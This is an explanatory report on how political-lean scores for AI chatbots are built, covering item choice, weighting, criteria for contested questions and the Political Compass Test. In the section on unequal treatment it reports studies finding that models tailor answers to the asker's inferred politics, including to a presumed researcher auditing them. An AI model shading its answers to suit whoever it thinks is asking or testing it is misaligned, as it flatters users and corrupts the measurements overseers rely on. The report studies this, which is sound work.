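# Choosing the questions used to measure political lean in AI models

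## How a political lean score is built

A political lean score is a number that places an AI model's answers on a scale from left to right. The models are large language models, the programs that write replies to typed requests, or prompts, in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To produce a score, a tester gives the model a list of political questions, marks each answer as left or right, and averages the marks. Academics, newspapers, think tanks and AI companies have published such scores, using lists that differ widely in length, subject and style.

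Public trust is one reason the scores matter. In Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a Washington Post test of six models, Dartmouth researcher Sean Westwood describes distrust of AI's neutrality as one of the few things Democrats and Republicans still share. An executive order by President Trump also requires the models that US federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which is hard to enforce without some way of measuring lean. A model's lean can also influence its users. Researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT, and members of both parties tended to shift toward the lean of the biased version they used. It is unclear how many people consult chatbots this way. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT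 say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton researchers, cites surveys that put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on how the surveyor asked.

### The choices behind one item

An item is one question, statement or writing request that a tester puts to a model and scores. One item from Smartvote, a Swiss online questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put this item and 66 others to 66 models.

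Whoever wrote the Swiss item had to choose a topic, low pay, and then a proposition about it. An item on tax credits for low earners, or on leaving wages to employers and unions, would have covered the same topic, but a model could easily take a different side on it. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, agreed both that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support and that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Its answer on welfare would be recorded as right-wing if a test included only the first statement, and as left-wing if it included only the second. After choosing a proposition, the writer chooses the wording, which in the Swiss item includes the amount of money.

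Test designers also choose the answer format. Smartvote offers yes, rather yes, rather no and no, with no neutral option. Barmettler scored unreadable answers at the midpoint of the scale, so a model that dodged a question received a centrist score on it. The Washington Post limited each model to 30 words, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that its model normally has more room for context. Such details can change results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the language of the test, the phrasing of the instructions and the layout of the answer options each shifted the scores of most models it covered.

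The tester then decides each item's direction, meaning whether agreement counts as left or right. Few people would dispute the direction of an item about the minimum wage, but other items are less clear. When two researchers on Faulborn's team independently labelled 89 political statements, their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people never differ. That is good agreement, but the direction of some statements still depended on who labelled them. Barmettler avoided hand labels by using the Smartvote answers of 184 elected members of the Swiss parliament. He computed the line along which those answers differed most, checked that the parties fell along it in their familiar left-right order, and then placed the models on the same line.

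A score also depends on how its items are weighted. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that averages all its topics equally, but acknowledges that an ideal test might weight them by salience, or how much an issue matters to the public at a given time. Even when every item counts equally, a list with ten items on immigration and one on taxes gives immigration ten times the weight of taxes.

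The last part of the score is the reference point, the position that a test treats as zero lean. It can be the midpoint of the answer scale, the average voter or, as in Barmettler's study, the centre of a parliament. Anthropic's test uses equal treatment of two opposing sides. These reference points can be far apart. For example, a model at the centre of Swiss politics may well be to the left of the median American voter.

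### The formula, and ten questions

Most of these choices fit into one line:

S = sum(w_i d_i r_i) / sum(w_i)

Here r_i is the model's agreement with item i, from -1 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). The item direction d_i is +1 if agreeing is right-wing and -1 if agreeing is left-wing, and w_i is the item's weight. A model that fully agrees with the minimum wage has r = 1 and d = -1, so the item contributes -1 before weighting. The score S runs from -1 (left on every item) to +1 (right on every item), and zero is the midpoint of the scale. To measure lean relative to the average voter instead, a tester has to compute the average voter's S on the same items and subtract it from the model's.

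Faulborn and colleagues use a similar formula. They subtract the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement separately for the right-wing and left-wing statements, then subtract the left figure from the right figure and halve the result. This is the same as choosing weights that make the two groups count equally, however many statements each contains, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero.

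Suppose a tester has ten questions of equal weight, and a model would answer six of them fully on the left and four fully on the right. Its score on all ten would be (-6 + 4) / 10 = -0.2, a mild left lean. These ten questions are the item pool, the larger collection from which a test draws. The tester has time for only five, and those five are the item set, meaning all the items in one test. The same model would score -0.6 if the set contained four questions it answers on the left and one it answers on the right, and +0.6 if the set contained one left answer and four right ones.

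There are 252 ways to draw five questions from ten, and they divide as follows:

| Answers in the five-item set | Score | Number of possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 left, 0 right | -1.0 | 6 |
| 4 left, 1 right | -0.6 | 60 |
| 3 left, 2 right | -0.2 | 120 |
| 2 left, 3 right | +0.2 | 60 |
| 1 left, 4 right | +0.6 | 6 |

A random draw of questions matches the full pool's score of -0.2 slightly less than half the time, and about one draw in four puts this left-leaning model right of centre. A longer list reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't prevent a tester from skewing the score, knowingly or not, through the choice of questions. The -0.2 could be skewed in the same way, because somebody chose the ten questions in the pool. The result also depends on how the questions are weighted and what the score is compared with. Doubling the weight of the four questions with right-wing answers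 changes the score from -0.2 to +0.14. If the average voter scores -0.4 on the same ten questions, a model scoring -0.2 is to the right of the public.

The choice of questions also affects the score when the items come from real surveys. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. The smaller set is arguably the better test, since being closer to Democrats means little where the two parties answer almost alike.

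### Three families of test

Ready-made political quizzes are the quickest option because the items and scoring come with them. There are also plenty of earlier results to compare against. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a website quiz of 62 propositions that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a comparison of seven chatbots on quizzes meant to place individuals on a partisan scale. But the tester has to accept someone else's choices, sometimes with little documentation of how they were made. Quizzes can also have too few questions, and the economic axis of the Political Compass Test has only 18. On any 18-item list with equal weights, changing one answer from full agreement to full disagreement moves S by 0.11.

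Opinion polls and voting guides supply questions that people have already answered, so the tester can compare a model with a real public or real parties. OpinionQA, a tool described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, compares the leanings of models with public opinion polling. Voting guides such as Smartvote are online questionnaires that match voters with parties or candidates. Some borrowed questions do not fit the new purpose. Barmettler had to drop eight of Smartvote's 75 questions because they asked respondents to divide up a budget, which his method could not handle. He notes that this removed some of the fiscal questions on which left and right differ most.

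In an open-ended test, the model writes freely and somebody scores the text, which is meant to reflect real use more closely. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow slice of everyday use, and describes a replacement with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. For Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 Swedish political issues. They classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral, then compared the results with the parties' positions in that autumn's election campaign. A multiple-choice answer gives r_i directly, but an essay has to be interpreted, at this scale usually by another AI model. The scorer also needs criteria.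 For example, *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores the substance of a text separately from the slant of its vocabulary.

### Stance, lean and unequal treatment

People use "political bias" for several different things, and a test for one of them can miss the others entirely.

An issue stance is a consistent tendency to take one side on one issue. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) call this issue bias in *IssueBench*, a large collection of writing requests modelled on real chatbot use, and point out that some of it is welcome, since almost nobody wants a model that is neutral about racism. A partisan lean is a pattern across many issues, and identifying one requires outside information about where parties or their voters stand. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, is a stance, and it is evidence of a lean only when combined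 with answers on other issues, such as taxes, policing and immigration. The formula for S measures lean, but because S is an average, it can hide individual stances. A model that is firmly left on the environment and firmly right on crime may score zero. Barmettler cites earlier work by Ceron and colleagues that found a similar mix, with models leaning left on the environment and welfare and right on law and order.

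Unequal treatment is a difference in how a model responds to people or requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic tests for it with pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low mark, whatever view it would give if asked for its own.

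The treatment can also depend on who is asking. In the Princeton audit, 160 ChatGPT users asked their own accounts the same questions about the 2026 midterm elections, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. Memory moved the answers slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Because the shift goes in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, much of it would cancel out in a score averaged over both groups.

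Törnberg and Schimmel found a far larger effect when the asker announced a party. On 500 especially partisan poll questions, the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' 70–77% of the time by default, but only 14–43% of the time when the prompt opened by saying that the asker was a conservative Republican. Saying that the asker was a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect, raising the share to 85–93%. They attribute this difference to the models already answering by default as if the asker were a researcher who expects left-leaning answers. If they are right, part of the lean measured in an ordinary test comes from the models adjusting their answers to suit the tester.

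### The usual finding

Most chat models score left of centre. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested did so by default on three separate instruments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in the Washington Post's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Even Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", did so in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the replies of 24 models to 30 political questions. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Their ratings were less uniform on the other 12, so a different selection of questions would have given a stronger or weaker result.

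Results from outside the United States are less consistent. The Chalmers team found five of its six models near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok the exception. Barmettler's Swiss results challenge the usual leftward finding more strongly, because they changed with the test. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with the parties of the left. But when he gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote, five of the eight he could compare agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. He acknowledges that switching from a four-point scale to yes or no probably accounts for some of the change in the size of the agreement scores, but argues that it does not explain the change in direction. The rest of this report examines how much of the leftward finding depends on the items.

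## Deciding whether a question is contested

In a test of political lean, a contested question is one to which the tester considers more than one answer legitimate. A tester who asks whether the government should tax large fortunes every year assumes that a reasonable model could answer either way, and so counts a firm answer as a sign of lean. Nobody would assume this about whether the Earth is flat. On many other questions, people disagree about both the answer and whether the question is still open, and the tester has to decide which of these to include.

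Philosophers of education have argued about this for decades, because teachers face the same choice. They distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that a particular answer is right, from non-directive teaching, which aims only to help students understand the options, and they disagree about which questions should be taught non-directively. Tillson (2017) points out in *When to Teach for Belief* that a teacher can, for example, encourage students to understand a political ideology without encouraging them to support or oppose it. A chatbot that sets out both sides of a question acts roughly like a non-directive teacher.

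### Counting who disagrees

The simplest criterion, which philosophers call the behavioural criterion, is whether the public is divided on the question. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, attributes it to Charles Bailey, who argued in 1971 that a question on any subject is controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it. Its main attraction for testers is that they can apply it with a poll, which leaves less room for their own opinions of the two sides.

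The usual objection to Bailey's criterion is that it would count far too much as controversial. Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, pointed out that some people deny the Earth is round, according to Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a student guide to one of Hand's papers. Bertucio mentions a 2014 assignment that required Californian eighth-graders to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda. Bailey's criterion would permit this assignment because Holocaust deniers exist. A tester could require dissenters to make up a minimum share of the public, but this would exclude only fringe beliefs, and large minorities can also be wrong.

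Polls can also miss open questions. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) quotes Hand's observation that many questions with several possible answers are too remote from people's concerns to cause much dispute.

A narrower test is whether political parties disagree about the question. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied 21 American teachers and their 1,001 students between 2005 and 2009, proposed a version of this test called the politically authentic criterion. As Jordan, a teacher, summarizes their argument in *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (2021), an issue qualifies if it has traction in public life, whether on ballots, in courts and legislatures, in party platforms or in political movements. They argue that students need practice with the political debates they will meet. Testers who measure political lean have another reason to consider party disagreement,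 because "left" and "right" get much of their meaning from parties.

If party disagreement is the test, a party can make a settled question contested just by disputing it. Hess and McAvoy recognise this and ask teachers to use judgement as well. The test can also leave out live disputes that don't follow party lines. For example, Jordan treats whether shops should be allowed to sell raw milk as an open question. It is a real policy issue but would make a poor measure of left and right.

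Hand's "political criterion" is different. It classes a moral question as controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights, do not imply an answer. He rejects it because it confuses what the state may enforce with what a teacher may recommend. A government shouldn't force people to eat vegetables, but schools can teach that vegetables are good for them. Anders and Shudak add that public values change. Divorce was seen as clearly wrong, then as controversial, and then became widely accepted, without anyone having to discover a better argument. A tester using the criterion would also exclude disputes that courts have ruled on but the public still argues about, such as gun ownership.

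Anders and Shudak prefer to ask whether the authoritative experts in the relevant fields disagree. This test works well for evolution and climate change, where the public is divided but experts mostly agree. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy*, a book review, describes a similar proposal: teachers should stay neutral only where both the public and the experts disagree, and should otherwise teach respect for expert judgement. But many political questions have no obvious experts. An embryologist can describe how a foetus develops, but has no special authority on whether it has a right to life.

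Testers also have to decide which source to treat as expert opinion. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, although no new research had established a link. A tester who relied on the agency's website rather than published studies would have had to reclassify the question.

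### Disputes that evidence cannot settle

Two people can agree on how many murders the death penalty prevents and still disagree about whether the state may execute anyone. This suggests also counting a question as contested when the dispute is about values and evidence cannot settle it. This criterion suits a lean score well because it separates differences in priorities from factual errors.

In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie wrote about a related idea, essentially contested concepts, which include democracy, art and social justice. People broadly value these things but disagree about which of their several parts matter most. Experts can establish that a picture was painted in oils and still disagree about whether it is a work of art, because they have different views of what art is for, and both sides can go on defending those views with good arguments. Gallie used "essentially"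 to mean that the disagreement is about the core of the concept, not only its borderline cases. The word "fair" is contested in this way in an item about a wealth tax. A supporter may think fairness means contributing according to one's ability to pay, while an opponent may think it means keeping money on which one has already paid tax.

But some disputes about values are settled. Whether slavery was wrong is a question of value that no experiment could answer, yet almost nobody would want a model to be balanced about it. IssueBench, the collection of writing requests described earlier, contains similar issues on which nearly everyone agrees. The criterion is also hard to apply to questions that mix values and facts, as most policy questions do. A person's view of the death penalty may depend on whether it deters murder and how often courts convict innocent people, which are both matters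 of evidence.

### Reasonable disagreement

Robert Dearden, another philosopher of education, proposed in 1981 that a question is controversial if people can take opposing sides on it without either side being unreasonable. This test, called the epistemic criterion, has the most support among the philosophers in this debate. It excludes Holocaust denial no matter how many people believe it, and slavery can count as settled under it even though the question is a moral one. Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of proof available at a given time. People could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the Moon, but on many points they no longer can.

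Hand's main argument for the criterion is that education should make people rational. If a teacher stays neutral wherever people disagree, he says, students will conclude that a belief needs consensus rather than evidence. The same worry applies to a chatbot that gives two sides equal space on every disputed question. Tillson, who accepts a limited version of the criterion, thinks Hand overstates the danger, since students don't conclude that a mathematics problem has no answer just because their teacher leaves them to find it.

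Hand also argues that a teacher can persuade students of an unproven claim only by non-rational means. Tillson replies that evidence may make it rational to believe something without making it irrational to doubt it, and a teacher could honestly present that evidence. He defends the criterion on different grounds for what he calls momentous propositions, which are those where being wrong is likely to do serious damage. His example is the link between smoking and cancer. Anyone who might smoke needs to know about it, so those who know have a duty to tell them. On this reasoning, false balance is worse about vaccines than about something that matters little.

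The problem is deciding who counts as reasonable. The philosopher David Archard objected that people can sincerely disagree about which reasons are good ones. Hand answered that conscientious people normally agree on this, but Bertucio finds that hard to reconcile with public debates about abortion, euthanasia and torture. Bertucio argues that without shared moral standards the epistemic criterion turns back into the behavioural one, because the majority, or the loudest group, will decide what is reasonable. Dearden himself conceded that serious and mature people could disagree over whether a question was controversial, and he offered no solution.

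Careful applications of the epistemic criterion to same-sex relationships have produced opposite results. In 2007 Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. In *Framing classroom discussion of same-sex marriage* (2013), he argued that the case for allowing same-sex couples to marry depends on a related ethical claim, that their relationships are as valuable as those of opposite-sex couples. Anders and Shudak apply the same criterion to same-sex marriage and call it controversial, because people on both sides have reached their views by reasoned argument. A tester who adopts the criterion will therefore still have to defend individual items.

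The debate continues. Hand's *Revisited* (2025) defends the epistemic criterion again, against an objection he calls the value worry. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies to liberals who would apply it only within limits that politically reasonable citizens could accept. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the search for a criterion rests on false assumptions and takes a more pragmatic view. Testers have some reason to sympathise with Sætra, but they can't be as flexible as a teacher who knows the class, because they have to fix the list of questions in advance and use the same one for every model.

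### Seven questions, five criteria

The table below applies the criteria to seven American questions. Its figures come from polls by the Pew Research Center (climate in 2023, abortion in 2024), Gallup (vaccines in 2024, same-sex marriage and the death penalty in 2025), the Washington Post and the University of Maryland (the 2020 election, in December 2023) and Reuters/Ipsos (a wealth tax, in 2020). The last three columns involve more judgement than the first two.

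| Question | Is the public divided? | Are the parties divided? | Are experts divided? | Does it turn on values? | Can reasonable people hold either answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans the main cause of climate change? | Yes: 46% say human activity, 26% natural patterns, 14% see no evidence of warming | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Unclear: 13% yes, 36% no, 51% unsure | Partly | No | No | No |
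| Did Biden legitimately win in 2020? | Yes: 62% yes, 36% no | Yes | No | No | No |
| Should same-sex marriage be legal? | Yes: 68% in favour | Voters more than platforms | No clear experts | Yes | Disputed |
| Should abortion be legal in most cases? | Yes: 63% in favour, 36% against | Yes | No clear experts | Yes | Yes |
| Should murderers face the death penalty? | Yes: 52% in favour, 44% against | Yes | On deterrence | Largely | Yes |
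| Should the very rich pay a yearly tax on wealth? | Yes: 64% in favour | Yes | On its economic effects | Partly | Yes |

The death penalty and a wealth tax count as contested under every criterion, and abortion does under all but the one that requires experts to be divided. The choice of criterion matters most for climate change and the 2020 election, which easily qualify if the tester goes by division among the public or the parties, but not if the tester goes by evidence. For vaccines, even the poll is hard to interpret, because about half the respondents had no firm view. A tester who counts only people with an opinion would find a majority of nearly three to one against a link, while one who counts everyone would find no majority for any answer.

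Same-sex marriage is hard to classify for other reasons. Gallup found support among 88% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans, so voters in the two parties clearly disagree. But the 2024 Republican platform dropped the party's earlier definition of marriage as the union of one man and one woman, which makes the official positions harder to tell apart. Hess calls questions like this "tipping", meaning that they are moving from open to settled or from settled to open. Jordan notes that same-sex marriage was tipping toward settled when Hess and McAvoy published their book in 2015. Questions can tip back, and a question settled in one country may be open in another.

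A tester can avoid some of these problems by asking a different question about the same topic. In an interview with Kappan, an education magazine, Hess says that whether humans cause climate change is a settled empirical question, but what governments should do about it is an open policy question. The other two factual questions in the table can also be replaced with policy questions. Learning Forward's *Learning to teach controversial issues* (2022) lists compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren as an open issue, and Jordan does the same for voter identification laws. A list of these policy questions would still cover climate, vaccines and elections, but a model would no longer look left-wing merely for getting the facts right.

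### Two ways to misclassify a question

Journalists also have to decide which questions deserve balance. In *The Uncensored War*, a 1986 book about coverage of the Vietnam War, the historian Daniel Hallin divided political discussion into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, reporters assume everyone agrees and do not look for an opposing view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they try to be neutral. In the sphere of deviance, they treat ideas as unworthy of a hearing. Hallin was describing how journalists behave, not where the boundaries should be, and those boundaries move with public opinion. A question can therefore feel settled to a tester mainly because colleagues agree about it.

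One possible error is to treat a settled matter as open. Hess says in GBH's *Politics in the Classroom* (2015) that doing this with climate change is dishonest to students. She and McAvoy also argue, in Jordan's account, that it encourages students to take known falsehoods seriously as evidence. The error also occurs outside science. In Tes' *Some topics are not open to debate*, Hand complains that some classroom materials ask teachers to give equal weight to conflicting views without considering which subjects deserve it, and that teachers have ended up treating even bullying as controversial. In a test of AI models, this error penalises accuracy. If the test rewards equal treatment, a model scores better by arguing that vaccines cause autism as persuasively as it argues that they don't, and a company that trains its models to do well on the test will get more essays like that.

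The opposite error is to treat an ongoing dispute as settled. Some of the teachers Hess and McAvoy studied wanted to teach same-sex marriage as a closed question because they considered opposition to it equivalent to racism. Bertucio points out that opponents would see this as another move in a conflict that wasn't over. A tester who makes this mistake usually drops the question from the list or keeps it as a question with a correct answer. Either way, a model can be completely one-sided on it without affecting its lean score.

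A tester can also call a question open and then treat it as closed. Joel Kushner, a teacher in Hess and McAvoy's study, asked his class to debate whether American interrogators should use torture. He later realised that the readings he had chosen steered students toward answering no. Hess and McAvoy thought he was wrong to do this, even though they understood his moral reasons. An item set can have the same fault if it words every item on a contested topic from one side's point of view.

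These decisions can change a score considerably. The model in the earlier example answered six of ten questions on the left and four on the right, for a score of -0.2. Suppose one of its left answers was support for same-sex marriage. A tester who considers that question settled will drop it, leaving five left answers and four right ones, for a score of -0.11. Another tester keeps it, adds the questions on climate change and the 2020 election, and counts the model's accurate answers to both as left-wing. The model then has eight left answers and four right ones, for a score of -0.33. The second tester reports three times as much lean as the first, although the model would answer each question the same way for both.

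### Factual items and the lean score

A separate question is whether accuracy itself pushes a model to the left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on this using reward models, which give each piece of text a numerical score. Developers use these scores in training to steer a chatbot toward the kind of answer they want. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers, scored left-leaning statements higher. Because preferences are subjective, the researchers then tried to train reward models on truth alone.

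The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, separately on four collections of true and false statements. The collections covered facts from Wikipedia, science, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts about the world. The resulting models scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size.

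Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations, political content and style. Political material made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training, so it could not have been the direct cause. To test for differences in style, they trained a crude model that used only sequences of three words. On the simple facts, which other AI models had written, the crude model leaned in a similar way, so style may well explain that part of the result. Style did not explain the results for the other three collections, and the researchers left the cause open.

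The results by topic don't fit very well with the explanation that the truth leans left. In the researchers' regression, the truth-trained models favoured the left-leaning statement by about 0.23 points on labour unions and 0.07 on climate change, and the right-leaning one by 0.03 on taxation and 0.15 on the death penalty. If the models had favoured left-wing statements because more of them were true, one would expect a large gap on climate change, where scientific evidence strongly supports one side of the factual dispute. Instead, the gap was more than three times as large on unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. GPT-3.5 also wrote the political statements, and may have made one side's sound more like statements of fact. The Pythia models were small even in 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of the size of the effect in current chatbots.

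The experiment suggests that testers should score accuracy and lean separately. If a factual item goes into the lean score, a correct answer counts as leaning toward one side. Testers could add factual items whose correct answers are inconvenient for the left, but the result would then depend on how many of each kind they found.

Leaving out factual items altogether also has a drawback, because a model can be biased about facts. A better measure of that bias is whether the model's errors favour one side. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about facts that are awkward for the right, but only 80% of those about facts that are awkward for the left. That is evidence of a left lean, provided the two groups of questions are equally difficult. A model that scores 95% on both shows no such lean, even if one party's voters would dispute more of its answers. Researchers can report this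 in a separate accuracy score and restrict the lean score to questions with more than one legitimate answer. The boundary between the two kinds of question will still move because, as Fulay and colleagues note, any factual issue can become politicised.

### When models have to recognise disagreement

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues at Meta (2025) had to decide which questions were contested so they could test whether AI models stay neutral when people disagree. They defined a no-consensus question as one that has multiple valid answers and on which human annotators, the people who label data for researchers, are likely to differ. They took questions from ten datasets and divided them into seven categories, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies.

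Where a dataset recorded how people had answered, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. They expressed the amount of disagreement as entropy:

H = -p log p - (1 - p) log(1 - p)

Here p is the share of people who chose one of the two answers. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 when people split evenly and 0 when they all agree. At the 70% cut-off H is 0.88, so by this measure a 70–30 split is close to an even one. With any such cut-off, a question can move on and off the list as opinion fluctuates. If a tester had applied the 70% cut-off to Gallup's figures, same-sex marriage would have been off the list in 2023, when 71% supported it, and back on in 2025, when 68% did.

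The researchers could not apply the cut-off to their political questions because they had no records of how people had answered them. They sampled 100 debate topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against, and another 100 questions on which web pages give conflicting evidence, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be "meta-disagreement" about whether such a question lacks consensus, the problem Dearden left unsolved in 1981. They also caution that a model need not be neutral just because people disagree. Countries differ on whether drinking alcohol is legal, for example, and a developer may want its model to take the local position.

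They tested five models in several roles. Each model answered the questions directly, with the option of calling them debatable. It also judged pairs of short texts that argued for opposite answers, either by comparing the two or by scoring each separately, and it judged debates between two copies of itself. The researchers counted a judge as neutral when it declared a tie or gave both sides the same score. On the ProCon topics, the models were neutral in the following percentages of cases:

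| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two texts | Scoring texts separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | Under 1 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | Under 1 | 26 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 30 | 38 |

The high neutrality rates for direct answers depend partly on the answer format. When GPT-4o had no explicit neutral option, its neutrality rate fell from 94% to 78% on the ProCon topics and from 85% to 31% on the questions with conflicting web evidence. A test that offers only agreement or disagreement may therefore record a stance from a model that would have called the question debatable if given that option.

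The low figures for judging are harder to interpret. The judges' instructions were to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so a judge that picked a winner may just have preferred the better essay. When the researchers replaced the essays with a bare yes and no, GPT-4o declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon topics, apparently because it rated both answers equally poor. But some of the judges' choices did look like positions on the issue itself. For example, they relied on constitutional precedent on the question of citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants.

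These models are now old, and a tie is a strict standard for neutrality. But many open-ended tests use one AI model to grade another's writing, which puts the grader in the judge's role. A model that gives balanced answers in conversation may still favor one side when grading. A tester can check this directly by giving the grader essays of similar quality for each side and seeing whether one side regularly wins.

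## Using the Political Compass and similar quizzes

Many researchers borrow the Political Compass Test instead of choosing and wording their own questions. The political journalist Wayne Brittenden put the test online in December 2000 and still edits it. Its economic axis runs from left to right and its social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Its creators acknowledge as an influence Theodor Adorno, a philosopher who studied which personality traits make people receptive to fascism.

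The Political Compass website describes the test as applicable to all democracies and treats left and right as essentially economic terms. It also says that the scale won't be adjusted to follow prevailing politics, so zero on the chart is the site's own idea of the centre, not the position of an average voter. The propositions are public, but the owners have a strict policy against releasing the scoring formula, according to the site's FAQ as quoted in iiab.live's *The Political Compass*.

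### From 62 answers to two coordinates

Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each proposition, with no neutral option. To work out the hidden formula, the team behind *Navigating the digital spectrum* filled in the questionnaire at random 372 times and recorded the coordinates that the site returned. They fitted a formula to 322 of these results and used it to predict the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on axes that run from -10 to 10, so the scoring is now known for practical purposes. Each coordinate C is a simple sum:

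C = b + v_1(a_1) + v_2(a_2) + ... + v_62(a_62)

Here a_1 is the answer to the first proposition, v_1(a_1) is the number of points that answer is worth, and b is a constant. Each axis has its own point values. Eighteen propositions affect only the economic coordinate and 43 affect only the social one. The remaining proposition, about whether a free market needs limits on monopolies, affects neither. An earlier reconstruction by another team counted 17 economic and 45 social items.

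With so few economic items, each one counts for more. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. Chance therefore affects the economic score more. A model answering at random would have an economic score with a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 1.2 for its social score.

The social axis has a different weakness, which is that its items are unbalanced. Agreement counts as left on nine economic items and right on the other nine, but the social items split 31 to 12. Judging by their wording, agreement is the authoritarian answer on the 31. A model that chose "strongly disagree" every time, regardless of the proposition, would score zero on the economic axis and land about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, would push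 the social score the other way.

### What the propositions ask

Several propositions are hard to answer because of how they are worded. One is that it is regrettable that many fortunes go to "people who simply manipulate money and contribute nothing to their society". A defender of financial markets might disagree because traders steer money toward useful businesses. Someone else might disagree because they think traders contribute nothing but don't mind. Both get the same points. Another is that nobody chooses their country of birth, "so it's foolish to be proud of it". The first half is a fact that everyone accepts, and a respondent who rejects only the conclusion has no way to show it.

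Other propositions are barely contested under the criteria in the previous section, including the claims that "our race has many superior qualities" and that astrology "accurately explains many things". Both count toward the score, so part of a model's libertarian score probably comes from rejecting racism and astrology, which conservative developers would also want their models to do.

The list is also dated. The researchers who reconstructed the scoring believe that the propositions and their weights have changed little since 2001. One item is the claim that it is regrettable that drinking water has become a "bottled, branded consumer product", which is an odd question in a country where tap water is unsafe. No item covers gun ownership, transgender rights or social media, and only one is directly about immigrants.

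Such complaints are nearly as old as the test. The blog post *Political Factors* (2003) called quizzes of this type ambiguous and "very leading", and the Political Compass only a little better than its predecessor. *why we made the political coordinates test* (2016), by CelebrityTypes, the makers of a rival quiz, criticised Adorno's original survey for asking leading questions and lacking reverse-scored items, on which agreement counts in the opposite direction.

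### Forced answers, paraphrases and free writing

Researchers took up the Political Compass anyway because it is free and familiar, and its result fits on a chart that readers understand at a glance. The site also publishes placements of politicians, so an article can show a chatbot next to Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The alternatives didn't look clearly better. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, note that four papers on AI models used the rival Political Coordinates Test, whose website also offers a quiz about pets and drinks.

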